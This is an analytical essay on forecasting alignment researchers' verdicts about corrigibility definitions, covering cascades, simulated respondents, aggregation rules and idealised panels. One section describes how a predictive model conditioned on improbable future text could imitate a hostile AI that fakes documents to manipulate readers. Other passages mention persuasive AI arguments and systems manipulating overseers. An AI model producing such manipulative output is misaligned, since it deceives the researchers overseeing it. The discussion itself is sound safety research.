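| Earlier votes | 20% |
| Earlier votes and a forecast that is right 65% of the time | 24% |
| Earlier votes and a forecast that is right 70% of the time | 30% |
| Earlier votes and a forecast that is right 80% of the time | 20% |
| Earlier votes and a forecast that is right 95% of the time | 5% |

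The forecast has to be right more than 80% of the time to improve on the ordinary cascade, and more than 91% of the time to beat 15 independent votes. It will be hard to make a verdict forecast that accurate, because it predicts what researchers will say. Even a perfect forecast of the 15 researchers' independent votes would be right about D only 91% of the time.

The forecast would also be self-fulfilling. It would match the vote every time, including the 30% of cases where both are wrong, and researchers who saw its near-perfect Brier score would trust the next forecast more.

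Real people don't follow so readily. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment in which members of the public judged whether news stories were true, with an AI's prediction beside each story. The average person gave the AI less weight than their own impression, but as much weight as three to six earlier judgments by other people. Most would never have followed the AI on its prediction alone, though a minority trusted it enough to cascade at once. In simulations, trusting a weak AI too much did more harm than trusting a strong one too little.

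### What seeing other people's estimates does

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested a mild form of social influence on 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, the students estimated facts such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, or the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's estimates for others, and no information about others' answers for the rest. They sat in separate cubicles, could not talk, and were paid only for accuracy, so they had no reason to conform for its own sake.

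When students saw others' estimates, their own estimates moved closer together, but the collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, yet the students became more confident.

Suppose the true value is 10 and two people guess 6 and 12. After seeing each other's guesses, they change them to 8 and 10. The average is 9 both times, so the group's estimate is no more accurate than before. But the average of their squared errors has fallen from 10 to 2, so each person may reasonably feel that the exchange helped. An outsider who saw only the second round would think the answer lay between 8 and 10, a range that only just includes the true value.

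Later work disputes how general the result is. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier research in which people estimated more accurately with feedback, either statistics or arguments, than without it. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends jointly on how centralised the network is and how people's first estimates are distributed. If every researcher reads the same published forecast, influence is almost completely centralised.

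The participants were not experts on any of these questions, and all of the questions had an answer. Researchers who have worked on corrigibility for years might hold on to their views more firmly than students guessing at crime statistics, and they are also less likely to find out if they are wrong.

### Experts who see an AI's answer

Most experiments on experts who see an AI's judgment come from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first on their own and then with an AI's estimate. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, and they seemed to move further under time pressure.

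If fifty researchers each moved their judgment halfway toward a shared forecast, half of the forecast's error would remain in their average, and adding more researchers would not reduce it. If the researchers' own errors were independent and about as large as the forecast's, their average would be about as accurate as that of four independent researchers.

A study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, tested how wrong advice affects radiologists' judgments. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones,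 so experience protected them only partly. The error rate in the study may not match that of any real product.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check, which is discouraging for conceptual questions because their answers are hard to check. It also reports that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Researchers may therefore defer to a predictor's forecast even when it comes with reasons, although if those reasons include a counterexample, they can at least check it.

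Effects in everyday work may be smaller. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, some physicians received reports prepared by a chatbot. A classifier could barely tell their notes from those of other physicians. That is good evidence against wholesale copying, though a test for systematic differences could miss a few cases where a physician adopted a wrong suggestion.

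Peer review is closer to what a panel of alignment researchers would do. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in which papers received both human and AI reviews. Most reviewers said the AI review had not changed their evaluation of the paper, and a minority said it had. These are self-reports, and reviewers may not notice when their opinions have shifted towards the AI's.

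### A thousand simulated researchers

Simulating researchers with a model instead of asking them would not make the judgments independent. If a team prompted one model to answer as a thousand different alignment researchers, the sample would look large, but every answer would contain that model's errors.

As with forecasts for individual researchers, adding more simulated answers reduces the sampling error but not the model's bias. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which the true share is 40%, the simulated share is 60%, and the confidence interval excludes the true share once the sample reaches about 18 simulated answers.

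They propose limiting the number of simulated answers based on how well the model predicts real ones. To find the limit, they take old questions that real people have answered and increase the number of simulated answers until the resulting intervals miss the real result too often. They then adjust the limit for a safety margin built into the intervals, and interpret the result as the number of real people the model is worth. On questions about social opinions in the United States, the best of the eight models they tested (GPT-4o) was worth about 58 people. On school mathematics questions, no model was worth more than about 20. These models are older than the current best ones, and nobody seems to have made the same calculation for alignment researchers.

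Simulated people also disagree too little, as the simulated finance chiefs did. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared reviews of 60 papers and found that AI reviews of the same paper were more similar to one another than human reviews were (0.882 versus 0.811 on a scale of text similarity). The AI reviewers often used identical phrases about papers with very different content.

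Changing the prompt or the model may not make judgments much more independent. In Dooskin's tests, judges that differed in model or prompt agreed closely with one another (κ between 0.74 and 0.88) but only weakly with the real outcomes (κ about 0.2). Sixteen model votes counted as about two independent ones. In the 31 cases where two runs both reached a unanimous verdict, the verdicts always matched. Yet the later run's unanimous verdicts predicted the outcomes slightly worse than chance.

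Forecasts of the group's verdict will also be wrong if they ignore researchers' influence on one another. Suppose an idea needs endorsements from at least seven of ten researchers, and each has a 30% chance of endorsing it. If they judge independently, the idea succeeds about 1% of the time. If there is a 30% chance that all ten instead follow the same essay, which itself has a 30% chance of endorsing the idea, that figure rises to about 10%. A team that simulates the researchers one at a time and treats them as independent will therefore be far too confident that the idea will fail.

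### Sealed votes and the spread of opinion

The simplest way to keep researchers' judgments independent is to collect each one before the researcher sees the forecast or anyone else's vote. The LMCA raters gave their judgments this way before their discussions. According to the Talmud, judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted from most junior to most senior, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still use similar orders. For the same reason, researchers should see a forecast last if they trust it more than their own judgment.

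After the sealed vote, researchers could see the forecast and one another's arguments and then vote again. The team should keep both votes. The second may well be better, since people will have heard objections they had missed, but the first is better evidence of how many people reached the conclusion separately. The difference between the two also shows how far the forecast moved people. Sealing the first vote can't undo years of reading the same forums, though, and researchers who have seen forecasts for similar definitions will still be influenced by them.

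Lu and colleagues simulated another remedy, showing different people different AI signals. This improved the results fairly reliably, whether the AI was strong or weak. Using it with verdict forecasts would require predictors that make different mistakes, and if Dooskin's results are typical, a second model would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

Organisers should also report how opinions are spread, as well as which side won. If ten researchers all give D a probability of 0.5, the average is the same as if five give it 0.9 and five give it 0.1. But in the second case some of them may know an argument that the others don't, and the organisers should ask the five doubters for their counterexample. It would also help to show votes by employer or research group, since nine endorsements from one organisation may be little more evidence than one. A narrow spread after discussion doesn't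 mean that the answer is precise, as the students' estimates showed.

### The surprisingly popular rule

Sometimes the people who know the answer are in the minority. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because they knew the city was large and historic. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, since both sides were about equally sure.

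Their solution is to ask everyone for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to say yes. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. People who thought Philadelphia was the capital expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who knew about Harrisburg expected to be outnumbered. There were fewer yes votes than predicted, so the rule picks no.

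The same could happen with a definition, D, that has a hidden flaw. Suppose 90% of researchers would endorse D if it were adequate, and 60% would endorse it if it were flawed, because most would miss the flaw. Researchers know these two rates but not whether D is adequate, and they start from even odds that it is.

- A researcher who votes yes now gives D a 0.6 chance of being adequate. She predicts 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78% yes votes.
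- A researcher who votes no gives D a 0.2 chance, and predicts 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66%.

If D is inadequate, 60 of 100 researchers vote yes and 40 vote no. Yes voters predict a 78% yes vote and no voters predict 66%, so the average prediction is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 66, or about 73%. Only 60% voted yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the rule correctly picks it. If D is adequate, 90% vote yes against an average prediction of 77%, and the rule picks yes. A simple majority would endorse D in both cases. With only 15 such researchers, the rule would still reject an inadequate definition about 91% of the time, compared with about 21% for a majority vote.

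Prelec and colleagues proved that the rule picks the best answer given the evidence the group has, if the group is large and people reason in this ideal way. They also tested it on 490 questions, including some that asked dermatologists whether skin lesions were malignant. The rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge.

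The test on art prices shows how the rule handles knowledge that everyone shares. The average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that knowledge once per person. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

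Prelec and colleagues say that the rule also works for claims nobody can verify, which makes it attractive for conceptual questions, but they tested it only on four kinds of question with known answers. The rule can find a flaw that a minority has noticed, but not one that everybody has missed, so it would not have corrected physicists' belief in the aether in 1880. It also works less well when people copy each other's votes, because it relies on each vote reflecting what the voter knows.

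The surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer that gets more support than respondents predicted, also depends on what people believe about their colleagues. NLP researchers overestimated their peers' faith in benchmarks, so the rule would have favoured the sceptical answer. Alignment researchers could similarly overestimate support for a definition whose supporters post a lot, which would bias the rule against it. Someone could also help an answer win by deliberately predicting too little support for it, though Prelec and colleagues describe a payment scheme that rewards honesty.

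### Could a model supply the predictions?

A good verdict forecast can't replace researchers' predictions about one another, though using one would be convenient because researchers would only have to vote. In the example, the rule needs a prediction between 60% and 90%, the shares of researchers expected to endorse D in the two possible cases. An accurate predictor would study D, work out that 60% of researchers will endorse it, and forecast 60%. The vote would match the forecast, so no answer would be surprisingly popular. If the model forecast 55% instead, "yes" would win because of the model's error.

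A model could still help if it answered a different question. It could forecast the share of yes votes if D is adequate and the share if it is not. If those forecasts were 90% and 60%, a vote of 60 out of 100 would clearly suggest that D is inadequate. But nobody could score these forecasts on conceptual questions, since nobody finds out whether D is adequate. Another option is to hide D from the model and ask what share of researchers usually endorse definitions of this kind. In the example the answer would be about 75%, and the rule would work. This requires a record of votes on similar definitions and agreement about which definitions are similar.

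The model could also forecast what researchers would predict about their colleagues, in this case 73%. People could score this forecast against real answers, and it keeps the mixture of ignorance and private knowledge that the rule needs. But the team can get the real predictions by adding one question to the survey, a question that each researcher could answer in a few seconds after spending ten minutes studying the definition.

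Replacing the voters with language models as well would be riskier. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) combines several language models' answers without an answer key, using how those answers correlate across many questions. It also examines why older methods that use this kind of second-order information can fail with models.

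## Can a predictor say what better-informed researchers would conclude?

A forecast of the panel's verdict is only as useful as the panel's judgment. In the earlier example, even certainty that the panel would endorse a definition D raised the chance that D was adequate only from 0.2 to 0.40. If the panel endorsed 90% of adequate definitions and 10% of inadequate ones, the chance would have risen to 0.69. One might therefore ask the predictor about a better-informed panel, a hypothetical group with more evidence, time or arguments than the real researchers have.

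Nobody can survey a hypothetical panel of better-informed researchers, so a predictor has to extrapolate from what real researchers do. How far it has to extrapolate depends on what "better-informed" means.

### Four ways to improve a panel

| Improvement | Question for the predictor | Data for training | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time | Would these ten researchers endorse D after a month's work on it? | Quick and slow judgments by the same people | Pay some of them to spend the month |
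| New evidence | Would they endorse D if an experiment came out a certain way? | Dated opinions from before and after past discoveries | Run the experiment, then ask them |
| The best arguments | Would they endorse D after hearing the strongest case on each side? | Votes before and after debates | Show the arguments to researchers chosen at random |
| No bias | Would they endorse D if only its merits influenced them? | Experiments that remove one known bias | None for the full question |

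A forecast for a panel with more time can alert researchers to a possible flaw they haven't found. If the predictor gives an answer a 0.8 chance of endorsement after ten minutes of study and 0.3 after a month, the forecasts suggest that a month would reveal a flaw that ten minutes wouldn't. Both numbers predict recorded opinions, so a team with enough money could run both panels and score the forecasts.

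When researchers' conclusions depend on evidence they don't have yet, the predictor should give a separate forecast for each possible result. Suppose a lab plans to train a small model to satisfy the toy stop-button definition and then see whether it manipulates its overseers. The predictor might give a 0.1 chance of endorsement if it does and 0.6 if it doesn't. After the experiment, people can score the forecast that matches the result. The predictor doesn't know the result beforehand, so it can only average over the possibilities. If it gives manipulation a 0.3 chance, its forecast for the panel after the experiment is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45.

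Arguments are different because they require no new observations. The predictor may already know, or be able to construct, the argument that would change the panel's mind. Its forecast of what the panel would conclude after hearing that argument can therefore contain information that the researchers lack.

Bias is the hardest case. A team could remove one bias at a time, for example by hiding the author's name from half of the respondents, as the LMCA team hid it from its raters. But nobody has observed a researcher with no biases. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Someone who has worked on shutdown for ten years may expect almost any capable system to resist it, and a colleague could call that either expertise or bias.

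### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

The most direct attempt to forecast what people would think after more time is *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), from the research organisation Ought and the University of Oxford. Careful judgments take a long time to collect: if finding the errors in a lecture takes five hours, collecting millions of such evaluations is impractical. Evans and colleagues therefore tried to predict slow judgments from many quick ones and a few slow ones.

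According to Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the work might also help in the longer term with distillation, in which developers train a fast system to predict the judgments of people who receive more and more assistance.

The team asked volunteers two kinds of question. In one, volunteers judged which of two quantities was larger, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it for another minute, and then had three more minutes to revise it again. In the other, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, with a search engine and up to six minutes for the last stage. The team collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, then measured how well several algorithms predicted slow judgments that it had held back from them.

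| Method | Error on quantities | Error on political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm, with all other slow judgments available | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best algorithm, with few slow judgments available | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Predict that everyone confidently gives the correct answer | 0.216 | 0.242 |

The errors are mean squared errors, so lower is better. The algorithms did only modestly better than predicting 50% every time, and the improvement was especially small for political statements. The last row shows that predicting people would always reach the correct answer did much worse than predicting 50%, so a better-informed panel may not agree with the truth. After up to four minutes on a quantity, or eight on a political statement, people were still well short of certainty.

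When all the other slow judgments were available, the best method used only other people's answers to the same question, not the question's text or who was answering. It therefore could not predict answers to a question that nobody had yet answered, such as one about a new definition of corrigibility.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor testing ground. The slow judgments were too similar to the quick ones, the differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, and there were too few questions (under 2,500 of each kind) for algorithms to learn from the wording. They recommended tasks that need more thought and allow richer answers. They had also asked researchers how useful machine learning papers were for their own work, which is closer to a conceptual judgment, but too few volunteers took part. The team's slides are titled *Predicting Human Deliberative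 Judgments* (2018).

Current language models can read the questions, so the problem with wording has probably gone, but slow judgments are still lacking. LMCA's researchers later collected the right kind of data by rating 52 critiques before and after discussion, but the sample is very small, and eight hours of discussion allowed only about nine minutes per critique. Forecasting what researchers would think after a month on one definition would mean extrapolating far beyond both datasets.

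### Observing informed researchers and making researchers informed

The views of researchers who are already well informed are an easier way to predict what the others would conclude if they caught up, but the prediction can be badly wrong because people choose what to read.

Suppose a field has 500 researchers in two schools, and a paper argues that D is adequate. School 1 has 100 researchers. 80% of them have read the paper, and 90% of those readers accept its argument. School 2 has the other 400. 10% of them have read the paper, and 20% of those readers accept its argument.

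| | Researchers | Have read the paper | Readers who accept it | Would accept it if everyone read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School 1 | 100 | 80 | 72 | 90 |
| School 2 | 400 | 40 | 8 | 80 |
| Whole field | 500 | 120 | 80 (67% of readers) | 170 (34% of the field) |

Among researchers who have read the paper, 67% accept it. If everyone in the field read it, 34% would. The question "What do researchers who have read the paper think?" could refer to either figure, because it doesn't specify whether the readers are those who chose to read the paper or the whole field after reading it.

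Researchers who study causation write the second quantity with a "do" operator, which marks something that someone makes happen:

P(accept | read) = Σ P(accept | read, school) × P(school | read)

P(accept | do(read)) = Σ P(accept | read, school) × P(school)

The sums run over the two schools and differ only in their weights. School 1 makes up two thirds of the readers but a fifth of the field.

The difference matters even more for a panel's verdict. Suppose a panel of ten endorses a conclusion if at least seven members agree with it. A panel drawn at random from the paper's existing readers would endorse its conclusion about 56% of the time. A panel drawn from the whole field, whose members all then read the paper, would endorse it about 2% of the time.

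A predictor that learns from text would easily give the first answer by mistake, because nearly all writing about a paper comes from people who chose to read it. To give the second answer, it has to infer why those people read it.

The 34% also depends on the assumption that non-readers in each school would react as that school's readers did. If the few readers in school 2 were unusually sympathetic, and only 5% of the others would accept the argument, the share would fall to 23%. If those readers had instead picked up the paper to refute it, and 40% of the others would accept it, the share would rise to 48%. Data on voluntary readers can't show how the others would react, but an experiment can. If a team paid 30 randomly chosen researchers to read the paper, the share who accepted it would have a standard error of about 9 points, small enough to tell 34% from 67%.

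The Scientist AI design already includes the "do" operator, which marks an event as an intervention. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to treat its own published predictions as interventions, which may change its probabilities for later events but not for earlier ones. The same operator could express "make every researcher read this paper". Seeing that a whole field has read a paper suggests that the paper was important, but making the whole field read it does not. To teach the predictor what an intervention is, Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which a prediction changes the outcome, and recording the results. Small experiments that assign reading at random would serve the same purpose here.

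### Asking for text from the future

Another idea is to skip the panel and ask a model to predict what alignment researchers will write when they know much more, such as posts on an alignment forum in 2050. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) analyses this idea and warns about it.

The paper treats a large language model as a predictor of what "cameras" will show, where the cameras are the process that collects text for training. A prompt conditions the model on some text existing, and the model then infers what kind of world would probably contain it. For example, someone who learns that people will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow should infer that it is already there today. The user can condition only on observations, not on the facts behind them, so a prompt can establish that a document claims to solve alignment but not that the solution works.

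Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no single solution, which is a fair prediction of what such a document would contain. With "ARC Technical Report" added (ARC is an alignment research group), it wrote a report claiming to present a solution, which may or may not have been its best attempt. GPT-3.5 also seemed to treat text dated in the future as fake. It often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, though it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. The model is old, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

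The warning is about who would have written such a document. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990 and from a computer in 2022. Similarly, the further the requested work goes beyond what people are likely to produce, the more likely the model is to predict the output of an AI system. If that system is hostile, the model would produce its best guess at what a hostile AI would want people to read.

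Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hostile and very capable AI already exists and could fake any document. If it assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that people would write the document in the prompt, about 9% of its predictions will imitate the AI. If that chance is only 1 in 100,000, about 91% will. Conditioning on further events doesn't solve the problem if the AI could fake those too. The probability that such an AI already exists therefore limits how unlikely a requested document can safely be.

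*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers several remedies:

- Users could describe a world in which AI progress has stopped, for instance because a disaster destroyed the chip factories. The floor still applies.
- Users could ask many small questions in parallel, each of them plausible for people to answer. They couldn't feed the answers into later questions, because research that appears overnight looks like the work of an AI.
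- Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, but a hostile AI might get people to write what it wants.
- Users could ask for less. They would list requests from likely to unlikely, measure how much the output improves along the list, and stop when it stops improving.

### What carries over to a predictor that reports probabilities

A bare probability such as 0.7 can't contain a manipulative essay, so the most alarming part of the warning doesn't apply to it. That part does apply if the predictor also returns the arguments it expects the panel to find convincing, because those are text and could be manipulative.

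Which world the predictor assumes does still matter here. Suppose a user asks how likely a panel would be to endorse D, given that it has made thirty years' worth of progress by next March. The most likely explanation for such fast progress is that AI systems did the research. If the predictor gives this explanation a probability of 60%, and expects a 0.9 chance of endorsement in that case and 0.2 otherwise, it will answer 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A user who wanted to know what people would conclude by themselves should have received 0.2.

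A user can at least look for the problem by asking the predictor how likely it is, given the condition in the question, that AI systems wrote the panel's arguments. The paper suggests asking a model for its probabilities to avoid conditions that it considers too unlikely. The Scientist AI is also meant to accept facts as conditions, so a user could add "no AI system contributed to these arguments". This relies on the same unproven separation of facts from reports as the direct question about D. But whether an AI wrote something is a plain fact, much more like whether the diamond is in the vault than whether a definition is adequate.

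A predictor may also be overconfident when a question assumes extreme conditions, such as a panel that will never exist, because such questions are likely to be unusual. Bengio and colleagues argue that overconfident answers will become rare across the questions users typically ask, but that after any finite amount of training the predictor may still be overconfident on unusual ones.

### Defining the answer by deliberation

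One can define the right answer as whatever a careful process of reflection would produce, instead of asking what some future group will write. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who posed the diamond problem, has proposed several versions of this. His *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) describes a precisely specified AI goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he didn't think it was an adequate solution to controlling AI.

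*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises that proposal, which specifies a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which the modelled brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is whatever way of scoring outcomes the brain settles on. This goal is easy to define but very hard to compute, like the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, so an AI would have to estimate it.

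A later version, in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, needs no simulated centuries. Let J be a function that instantly returns an answer to any question. A person receives a question Q and has a few days to answer it. They can reason, write programs, run experiments, talk to friends, and call J on any other question. Write Rᴶ(Q) for the answer that they give at the end. J reflects the person's considered judgment if, for every question,

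J(Q) = Rᴶ(Q)

In other words, a few more days of thought would change none of J's answers. At least one such J always exists if J may choose some answers at random.

Suppose a researcher uses this method to decide whether D captures the informal idea of corrigibility. She might ask J whether any system satisfies D while manipulating its overseers, what the best reply to that case is, and which ways of searching for counterexamples she has overlooked. Each reply is what she would have said after spending a few days on that question with J's help. She could in effect consider every objection in as much detail as she liked.

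A predictor can stand in for J by predicting the researcher's answers to 99% of questions. She spends days answering each of the other 1%, and her answers become training data for the predictor. With 1,000 questions at three days each, she would work for 30 days instead of 3,000. The training questions must resemble the ones she actually asks, because a predictor could be right about 99.999% of randomly generated questions, nearly all of which are gibberish, and still be wrong about every real one.

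Christiano also gave reasons for doubt. A four-year-old who followed this procedure would not reach sensible views on political economy, and adults may likewise fail on harder subjects, though he thought there was a good chance that they wouldn't. There might also be an answer that satisfies the equation because anyone who reads it repeats it in reply to every other question. He suggested that people could guard against this by first asking J whether reading an answer would lead them into a mistake.

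A more ordinary problem is that the equation can have more than one solution. Suppose the researcher answers "Is D adequate?" by asking J whether careful researchers would accept D, and answers that question by asking J whether D is adequate. Answering "yes" to both questions satisfies the equation, and so does answering "no" to both. A predictor that gave either pair of answers would match her real answers every time. The 1% of cases in which she deliberates therefore test whether the predictor correctly predicts what she would say with its help, not whether the process reaches good conclusions. Nobody understands very well why long reflection sometimes improves people's views, and someone who reflects alone may get stuck.

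### Who counts as better informed?

In weather forecasting, we can tell who is better informed by checking whose forecasts come true. Conceptual questions have no such record, so people may judge who is informed by whether they reach the right answer. Researchers who find the manipulation case decisive against the toy definition may say that anyone who still endorses the definition has not understood the case. If the organisers accept that, they have ruled out in advance that a better-informed panel could endorse the definition. Similarly, school 1 could say that its paper is essential reading, while school 2 says that reading it is a waste of a week.

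The organisers can reduce this problem by choosing criteria that don't mention conclusions. For example, they could require a set number of hours spent on the question, a reading list to which each school contributes half, and the ability to state each side's case in words that its supporters accept. These criteria aren't perfectly neutral, since giving each school half of the list favours the smaller one. But the predictor can forecast the verdict under several criteria, and if the forecasts agree, the choice among them doesn't matter.

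### Arguments in a different order

Even with a fixed list of arguments, the panel's conclusion may depend on the order in which its members hear them. The order would not affect an ideal reasoner's conclusion. If one argument favours D by 4 to 1 and another counts against it by 4 to 1, an ideal reasoner who starts at even odds ends at even odds, whichever argument comes first.

People tend to discount arguments against what they already think, so what a researcher would conclude after hearing the best arguments can depend on the order in which she hears them. Suppose she starts at even odds on a claim and hears one argument for it and one against. She counts each at 4 to 1, or at only 2 to 1 if it opposes her current view. If she hears the favourable argument first, she moves to 4 to 1 in favour, and the objection then brings her down to 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. If she hears the objection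 first, she ends at 1 to 2, or 0.33.

A team could present the arguments together in writing, which might weaken the effect of order, or ask the predictor for a verdict under many random orders. If the verdict changes with the order, the team should report that more argument wouldn't settle the question for this panel. An average of 0.5 across the orders would hide this.

### Persuasive arguments

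"The best arguments" can mean the soundest or the most convincing, and people can measure only the second. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Arguments can persuade people in these ways without being sound.

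If an AI system wrote the arguments, a forecast of what the panel would conclude after reading them might mostly measure how persuasive the system is. One test is to ask for two forecasts, one for after the panel reads the most persuasive case for D and one for after it reads the most persuasive case against it. If the forecasts are 0.85 and 0.15, the panel's conclusion depends on which case it reads. If both are near 0.2, the panel would probably still find the objections to D convincing after reading a persuasive case for it.

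Skilled advocacy matters less when the arguments are counterexamples, because researchers can check those themselves. A forecast of what a panel would conclude after seeing only counterexamples is therefore safer to rely on, but it provides little evidence about whether a definition succeeds.

### The debate over ideal advisers

Philosophers have long debated whether an idealised person's opinion can be a standard for real people. Ideal-advisor theories hold that what is good or right is what a suitably improved judge would want or approve. In 1952 Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows all the non-moral facts and is impartial, dispassionate and otherwise normal. In the 1980s Peter Railton suggested that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want them to want in their actual situation.

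In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati developed the objection that no single person could take in everything a fully informed adviser would need to know. Some kinds of life look different to the people living them, and living one may change how a person sees another. Someone who has spent ten years on the 2015 conditions for corrigibility can't also see the subject as a newcomer does. Other philosophers argue that an omniscient agent couldn't deliberate, because it would already know what it would choose.

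These objections are less serious for a forecast than for the theories, because a forecast doesn't have to be about an omniscient researcher. It can be about an ordinary panel that has studied D for a month and includes both veterans and newcomers. As the idealisation becomes more extreme, the objections become more serious and the forecast becomes harder to check.

David Enoch asked in 2005 why we should idealise, that is, give more weight to the attitudes people would have if they were better informed. We trust a thermometer in the shade more than one in direct sunlight because the air has a temperature that doesn't depend on either thermometer. If nothing is good apart from people's attitudes, there is no such independent fact for better-informed attitudes to track, so it is unclear why they should count for more. Sobel replied that an uninformed attitude is often not about the thing in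 question. A researcher who endorses definition D because she wrongly thinks it excludes manipulation is endorsing some other definition. If she were better informed, her opinion would be about D, and that is reason enough to prefer it, whether or not an independent fact exists.

How much this dispute matters depends on how we read "adequate". On the formal reading, there is an independent fact, and a better-informed panel is better at finding it. On the normative reading, Enoch's question applies in full. On the conceptual reading, Sobel's reply seems enough, because we want to know whether D matches the researchers' idea, and people who misunderstand D can't tell us.

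In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith says he thinks that idealised attitudes do not provide a privileged standard of value, at least without strong empirical assumptions. He accepts that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give to various processes and hypothetical people. Beyond that, he argues, you can't forever try to approximate the self you would become, and must partly create yourself. The research organisation Forethought has published an essay with the more trusting view that if a wiser and more reflective version of you would be motivated to do something, that gives you a reason to do it.

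The two views differ less than they seem to when applied to a forecast. Even on Carlsmith's view, researchers may decide to give a better-informed panel a lot of weight. But they have to decide for themselves which panel to give weight to and how much, even if a predictor reports what each panel would say.

### Forecasts that nothing will score

The panel a user chooses will never vote, but a team can still score forecasts of what researchers conclude after less study. It could randomly assign researchers to spend ten minutes, a day or a week on D, and compare their verdicts with forecasts made in advance. Suppose 70% endorse D after ten minutes, 58% after a day and 54% after a week, and the predictor is close each time. The changes are getting smaller, so a forecast of about 50% after a month would be fairly credible.

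Opinions don't always change so smoothly. A curve of Harms's opinion of his formula for power would have been nearly flat until he found the counterexample. Bengio and colleagues assume that the causal mechanisms behind future events already operate in the past. If so, a predictor could learn how researchers react to a counterexample. But whether a counterexample to D exists depends on D, and a predictor can't learn that from past reactions to other definitions.

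A predictor that can't work this out should spread its probability widely, but a single number may not show whether it has. A forecast that half of the researchers would endorse D after a year could mean that the predictor expects lasting disagreement, or that it expects near-unanimity but doesn't know in which direction. The user can tell which by asking how likely it is that at least nine of ten researchers would end up on the same side. If each researcher is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the answer is about 2%. If the predictor thinks either 95% or 5% of the field would endorse D, the answer is about 91%, and a year of real work on D would probably be worth funding.
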